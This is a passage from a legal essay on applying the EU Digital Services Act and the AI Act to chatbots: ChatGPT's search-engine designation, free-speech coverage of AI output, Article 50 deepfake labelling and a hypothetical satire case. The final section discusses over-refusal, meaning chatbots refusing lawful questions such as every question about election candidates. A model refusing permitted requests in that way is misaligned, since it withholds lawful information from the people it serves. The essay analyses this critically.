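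Bassini's view of how the DSA could apply to large language models has shifted slightly. In 2025 he concluded that there was "no solid basis" for reading the current DSA to cover them, since generative AI was almost unknown when legislators drafted it. He thought Recital 119 of the AI Act might bring in some standalone systems, because it calls for a technology-neutral reading of the DSA and accepts that AI systems may be provided as intermediary services or parts of them. In their 2026 post, Bassini and Palumbo put less weight on the recitals, concluding that Recitals 118 and 119 only coordinate the two laws' rules on risk management and leave content moderation open. They argue instead from the practical benefits, and propose applying either the DSA itself or "an ad hoc regime based on the DSA". The second option is legally more cautious, because a recital cannot widen the scope of another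 regulation, but new legislation can. They do not set out what the new regime would contain.

### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

The main legal objection, which Bassini and Palumbo attribute to Edwards and colleagues, is that a chatbot's output is not third-party content. A social network stores what its users write, but a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt, and the system generates the answer. On this view the provider looks more like a publisher, which has no exemption. To count as an online platform, a service must also disseminate information to the public, and a private answer to one person hardly does that.

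In his 2025 article Bassini replied that chatbots do not fit the category of publisher either, because a publisher chooses what to print, while the provider of a language model neither knows nor controls each answer. This is a fair description of how the models work, but the exemption depends on somebody else having created the content as well as on lack of control. The provider chose the training data, the safety filters and the tone of the answers, and it is in a better position than the user to prevent false answers.

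Beatriz Botero Arcila, a legal scholar, made a different argument in a 2023 article that Bassini discusses at length. She began with the DSA's definition of an online search engine, a service in which users enter queries "to search, in principle, all websites" and which returns results "in any format". A chatbot also takes a query and returns related information. She argued that if the format does not matter, it may not matter that the answer is a newly written paragraph instead of a list of links. She added that the provider exercises no editorial control, because the system only predicts which words go together.

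Her reading of "any format" is persuasive, but chatbots may not meet two other parts of the definition. It covers only "an intermediary service", so a service that returns answers in an unusual format must still be an intermediary, and whether chatbots are intermediaries is disputed. The definition also requires the service to search websites, which a model that answers purely from its training does not do. OpenAI has largely removed this second problem by building web search into ChatGPT.

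### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service to receive this status. OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT can answer queries "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI did not contest this description, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, so the courts may not test it soon.

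The Commission thus reached the result Botero Arcila had argued for and Bassini had thought poorly founded. Tobias Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, considers it defensible in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026). He also relies on the words "any format" and expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users. He hopes the AI Act will deal with risks in the model while the DSA covers the service as people use it, which is close to the division Bassini and Palumbo want. But he agrees with them that some DSA rules fit badly, because legislators wrote them for services that spread other people's content.

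One such rule requires very large services that recommend content to offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user, such as a chronological feed on a social network. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that this is harder to apply to a chatbot, because even if users switch off its memory of earlier sessions, it still adapts within a single conversation to what they reveal about their health, politics or feelings. Difficulties like this are a good argument for the purpose-made regime.

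The designation does not settle whether OpenAI gets a liability exemption along with its obligations. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied such an exemption and treated the model's output as third-party material. But the DSA also defines search engines as intermediaries, and it does not specify which of its exemptions applies to them. OpenAI could therefore still claim one, and a court would have to decide whether the exemption covers text that ChatGPT wrote.

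It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but note that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which does not necessarily search the web. Stan, citing Politico, gives the example of an election. The DSA should apply if a user asks for a list of local candidates, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Before the designation, the lawyer Joan Barata objected in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

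Vermeulen and Lemoine see a solution in the DSA's requirement that a search engine also assess its "related systems", since the chat function is arguably one. Vergnolle makes the same argument about Grok and X. The argument matters for Bassini and Palumbo's example because a user who talks to ChatGPT about self-harm will often do so without triggering a web search. If the chat function is a related system, OpenAI has to assess and reduce that risk, including through the interface. If it isn't, the conversation remains in the gap that Bassini and Palumbo described, even though the DSA now covers the product.

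The answer also affects OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Under Recital 118, when a company builds a model into a very large search engine, complying with the DSA's risk management rules normally counts as complying with the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This avoids duplicate work if the DSA assessment is thorough. If OpenAI left the chat function out of its assessment, as X left out Grok, the AI Office would have good reason not to accept that assessment as a substitute.

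## Restricting and labelling AI-generated content

In "Speech without a Speaker" (July 2025), Bassini considers whether free-speech guarantees apply to text that no person wrote, which partly determines whether a government may restrict what a chatbot writes. He distinguishes coverage, which means that a guarantee applies and the state must justify any restriction, from protection, which means that the guarantee defeats a particular restriction. He argues that free-speech guarantees cover AI output, but that the state may still restrict some of it.

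### Why looking for a speaker fails

Freedom of expression is primarily a right to speak, so the obvious first step is to identify the speaker. That could be the AI system itself. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge speech without specifying whose speech is protected, and American courts have relied on this to grant corporations free-speech rights. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski argued in 2017 that AI speakers could qualify on the same reasoning. The European texts give the right to "everyone". The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the Convention, has extended it to companies, particularly in the media, but extending it to a machine would be a much bigger step.

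Bassini doubts that an AI system's programmers can be treated as the speakers of its output, because the system infers from data how to produce that output and can depart from anything they put in. Calling the output their speech would be a legal fiction. He concludes that the search for a speaker is awkward and perhaps impossible.

Bassini deliberately leaves out the users who write the prompts, because he thinks they have less power to shape public debate. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers factual questions, but it fits deepfakes less well, since the person who makes one often knows exactly what it should show.

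### The right to receive information

Bassini therefore argues from the reader's point of view. He borrows an example from the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in which a government censors a political novel. The censorship is just as bad for the reader whether Tolstoy or an algorithm wrote the novel. Bassini puts most weight on distrust of government, because a state that controls what language models can write also controls what people can find and read.

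In Europe this argument has a basis in the text of Article 10, which protects the right to receive information and ideas as well as to impart them. Bassini's main example is *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015). The Turkish authorities had blocked all of YouTube to prevent access to ten web pages, and some law professors complained that they had lost a source of information. The Court accepted them as victims even though the order was not aimed at them, and found a violation of Article 10 because the blocking had no basis in law.

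*Cengiz* shows that people can enforce their right to receive information when the state has acted against somebody else. But the YouTube videos in that case were made by people, so it does not show that the right extends to AI output. Bassini cites no case in which the Court applied Article 10 to such output, and he is suitably cautious in concluding that there is "no apparent reason" to exclude it.

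German media regulators have received similar advice. According to a report for their association, die medienanstalten, the prevailing view is that freedom of communication extends to AI as a means of communication. The same limits apply as for people, so a proven falsehood gets no extra protection because a machine generated it. This approach treats AI as a tool, which brings the person using it back into consideration.

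Bassini's focus on the reader also helps his proposal on liability, though he doesn't make the connection. A provider that claimed to be the speaker could hardly claim a liability exemption meant for services with no editorial role. If the right belongs to the reader, the provider can claim the exemption without also having to claim to be the speaker.

### The objection that machines mean nothing

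Critics can reply that a language model has no rights, because rights belong to people, and that its output is not speech, because the model means nothing by the words it produces.

Only a victim of a violation can complain under the Convention, and Katja de Vries, a legal scholar whom Bassini discusses, argues that an AI system cannot be one. A Florida court questioned whether chatbot output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company after her teenage son, who had become emotionally dependent on its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, because the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* recounts that the case later settled without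 a definitive answer.

In *Artificial Constitutionalism?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Giovana Lopes and Bassini answer the point about rights by arguing that freedom of speech also protects listeners, who are human. De Vries herself thinks the right to receive information is the best basis for protecting AI output. On meaning, Bassini follows Kaminski, who thinks it matters whether the people who encounter a work read it as speech. Lopes and Bassini add that the US Supreme Court has protected video games without tying their content to a particular speaker.

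The reply on meaning is weaker, because people also understand a satnav's directions or a fault code on a washing machine, and few would call those speech. Tim Wu, another American scholar, would exclude machine communications that merely perform a function. Bassini accepts that not every use of generative AI is speech, but he gives no rule for telling which uses are. The lack of a rule matters less for political content, which would count as speech under almost any rule.

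Salib argued in a 2024 law review article that AI outputs belong in categories of speech that the First Amendment protects less. Bassini could accept much of this argument, since it concerns how strong the protection is.

### When the state may restrict AI output

Article 10 requires a restriction to have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it will apply. The restriction must pursue an aim that the article lists, such as protecting health or the reputation and rights of others. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, meaning it must meet a real need and go no further than that need requires.

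Bassini's examples of permissible rules are bans on defamatory output and on using language models in school exams. The exam ban has an obvious purpose and leaves pupils free to use the same chatbot at home. A law forbidding chatbots to criticise the government would not be permissible, because protecting ministers from criticism is not a legitimate aim.

It is harder to justify restricting false but lawful content. Bassini finds no established general right to accurate information, which a government might otherwise cite to restrict AI systems that spread falsehoods. The Court referred to a right of the public to be "properly informed" in *Sunday Times v UK* in 1979, but dropped the word "properly" in later cases. It has since held that states must ensure access to impartial and accurate information through public broadcasting, and that information from public authorities should be reliable.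 Those rulings concern media pluralism and the state's own information, and do not clearly require the state to correct what a private company's chatbot tells people. On this reading, a government that wants to restrict a false answer has to point to some other harm, such as harm to public health or a person's reputation.

### The four duties of Article 50

The AI Act requires disclosure for most synthetic content rather than banning it. Article 50 contains four duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

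| AI system or content | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and other systems that interact with people | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious; some law enforcement systems |
| Synthetic images, audio, video and text | Provider | Mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable | Standard editing; changes that are not substantial; some law enforcement systems |
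| Emotion recognition, and sorting people by biometric data | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to the system | Some law enforcement systems |
| Deepfakes, and published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Lighter rules for art and satire; no label for text after human review under editorial responsibility; some law enforcement uses |

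A mark is a signal in the file that software can read, while a label is something a person can see or hear, so a deployer who publishes a deepfake cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark. ICTRecht points out that a watermark alone is not enough for the provider either, because there must also be a tool that detects it.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found that only 38% of the AI image generators it examined had adequate watermarking and 18% labelled deepfakes. The grace period for marking content from existing systems has now ended.

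The European Commission set out the details in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There is also a voluntary code on marking and labelling, separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission judged the voluntary code adequate in July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

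The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The deployer must consider everyone reasonably likely to see the content, including children and older people, who may be easier to mislead.

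The exception for text has two conditions. First, a person with relevant knowledge must review the substance, or an editor must exercise real control over it. Second, someone must take legal responsibility for publication. The review must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If an AI system rewrites the article after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. A newspaper with normal editorial procedures should meet these conditions with little difficulty, but a website that publishes hundreds of unread AI articles about politics will have to label them. Deepfakes have no similar exception, so a newspaper must label a deepfake even if its editor has checked it.

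If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so the ordinary rule applies if the audience could be unsure what kind of work it is.

Some also doubt how much labels help. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, cites research finding that, outside entertainment, an AI label does not give people enough information to assess the content. In Tech Policy Press' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now in Effect*, campaigners who work on deepfakes warn that "a label is not the same as protection". For example, labelling a pornographic video as fake does little for a woman whose face somebody has put into it.

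### A satirical deepfake under Bassini's test

Bassini does not discuss Article 50 in his 2025 article or in his two Verfassungsblog posts on generative AI. He comes closest in his April 2026 post with Palumbo, where they call for filters against deepfakes. In his introduction to the journal issue from the same month, Bassini mentions the Act's transparency duties only to summarise an essay by Thomas Margoni and Leona King on general-purpose models. What follows is an inference from his general argument, applied to an invented case.

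Suppose a small comedy website makes two AI-generated videos of a real prime minister who has cut health spending. In one, he wears a crown and auctions hospital beds to cheering bankers. In the other, he stands at his usual lectern and calmly announces that patients will pay for their beds by the hour. He doesn't offer a discount for sleeping upright until the last ten seconds.

Freedom of expression covers both videos. The argument about machines hardly matters here, because the comedians are human speakers who chose the message, and their audience has a right to receive it. A labelling duty is a mild restriction, but it still makes the comedians say something they would prefer to leave out.

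The duty has a basis in law, although the word "evidently" makes it hard for the comedians to predict how a regulator will treat their joke. The state could justify the duty's aim by citing the prime minister's reputation, or the rights of patients whom the second video might mislead about their care, so it does not need to rely on a general right not to be disinformed.

Almost nobody will believe the auction video, so there is little need for a label, but the law requires only a discreet one, such as a short caption, which is probably proportionate. The lectern video could fool people, especially those who stop watching early, so the ordinary label applies from the start. This label is more necessary, but it also harms the satire more because it gives away the joke. A court would probably accept the label if the video circulated widely. It should be less willing to accept a heavy fine for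 a reasonable mistake about what counts as evident.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. If the website's turnover is €200,000, it could be fined at most €6,000. That is still a lot for a few comedians, and they might stop making the second kind of video.

A law that banned both videos would be much harder to defend. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private individuals. A label would also prevent most of the deception while leaving the videos online. Article 50 would not apply to somebody who made either video privately for fun, however many people it fooled.

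### The Future of Free Speech's assessment

In *"That Violates My Policies"*, published in October 2025, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States, compared how the EU and five countries treat AI-generated content. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) and other experts assessed laws and public policies against international human rights law. They looked at defamation, explicit content, hate speech, political content and copyright, and at measures that promote expression, such as AI literacy programmes.

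The EU came second with 91.3%, behind the United States with 93.8% and ahead of Brazil, South Korea, India and China. A judgement about six very different legal systems can't be this precise, so a gap of 2.5 points means little. The result is more useful as evidence against the view that European regulation has already crippled free expression in AI, although the assessment came out before Article 50 applied.

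Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues were concerned about the EU's broad hate speech rules and its "poorly defined" provisions on systemic risk. Researchers from the same think tank explain the second concern in Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI*. Dutch authorities had warned that chatbots gave biased voting advice and might breach the AI Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole", and almost any political answer might have such effects in somebody's view. The researchers compare the Dutch warning with the Trump administration's complaints about "woke" AI because in both cases officials object to chatbots' political content.

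The Dutch authorities may still be right. A chatbot that steers voters towards a few parties could do real harm, and a regulator can investigate this without favouring any party. But a less scrupulous regulator could use the same words to put pressure on a company whose chatbot criticised the government.

### Harmful but lawful answers

The same concern applies to Bassini's proposal to extend the DSA's duties to chatbots. In their April 2026 post, he and Palumbo call for these duties to address disinformation and other "illegal or harmful speech". Yet in his 2025 article, he stresses that disinformation is not necessarily illegal and may have constitutional protection. He acknowledges that harmful but lawful content is a problem, though not one unique to AI, but he does not apply the Article 10 test to the DSA's duties.

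Some of these measures would probably pass. A chatbot that shows a helpline number to a user who talks about suicide protects that person's health and withholds little or no information. Audits and researcher access do not restrict any particular answer.

The duty to reduce risks to public debate and elections is more doubtful. It has a basis in law, but a provider cannot easily foresee which answers a regulator will regard as a risk. It also affects chatbots differently from social networks. A network can leave a misleading post up but show it to fewer people or add a warning. A chatbot provider can add a warning too, but its other main options are to change the answer or refuse to give one.

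A provider worried about false claims in an election might make its chatbot refuse every question about candidates. This would block some falsehoods but also many accurate answers, much as Turkey blocked all of YouTube because of ten pages. The comparison is not exact, because the company would choose the measure and Article 10 mainly restrains states. But if the company acted under threat of a fine, the state would bear part of the responsibility.

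Companies already have wide discretion to restrict AI-generated content. In 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested eight leading models with 512 lawful but controversial prompts. Outright refusals had become rare, but the companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague. A vague legal duty would give companies a reason to become more cautious again.

Bassini cites a partial answer, Article 14(4) of the DSA, which requires intermediaries to respect users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce restrictions in their terms of service. If the DSA applied to chatbots in full, users could invoke this rule against excessive refusals. To meet Bassini's own standard, though, the purpose-made regime that he and Palumbo suggest would also have to specify which lawful answers a provider must treat as a risk, and what harm justifies doing so.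 Health advice that could injure someone is a plausible candidate, unlike a one-sided answer about tax policy.
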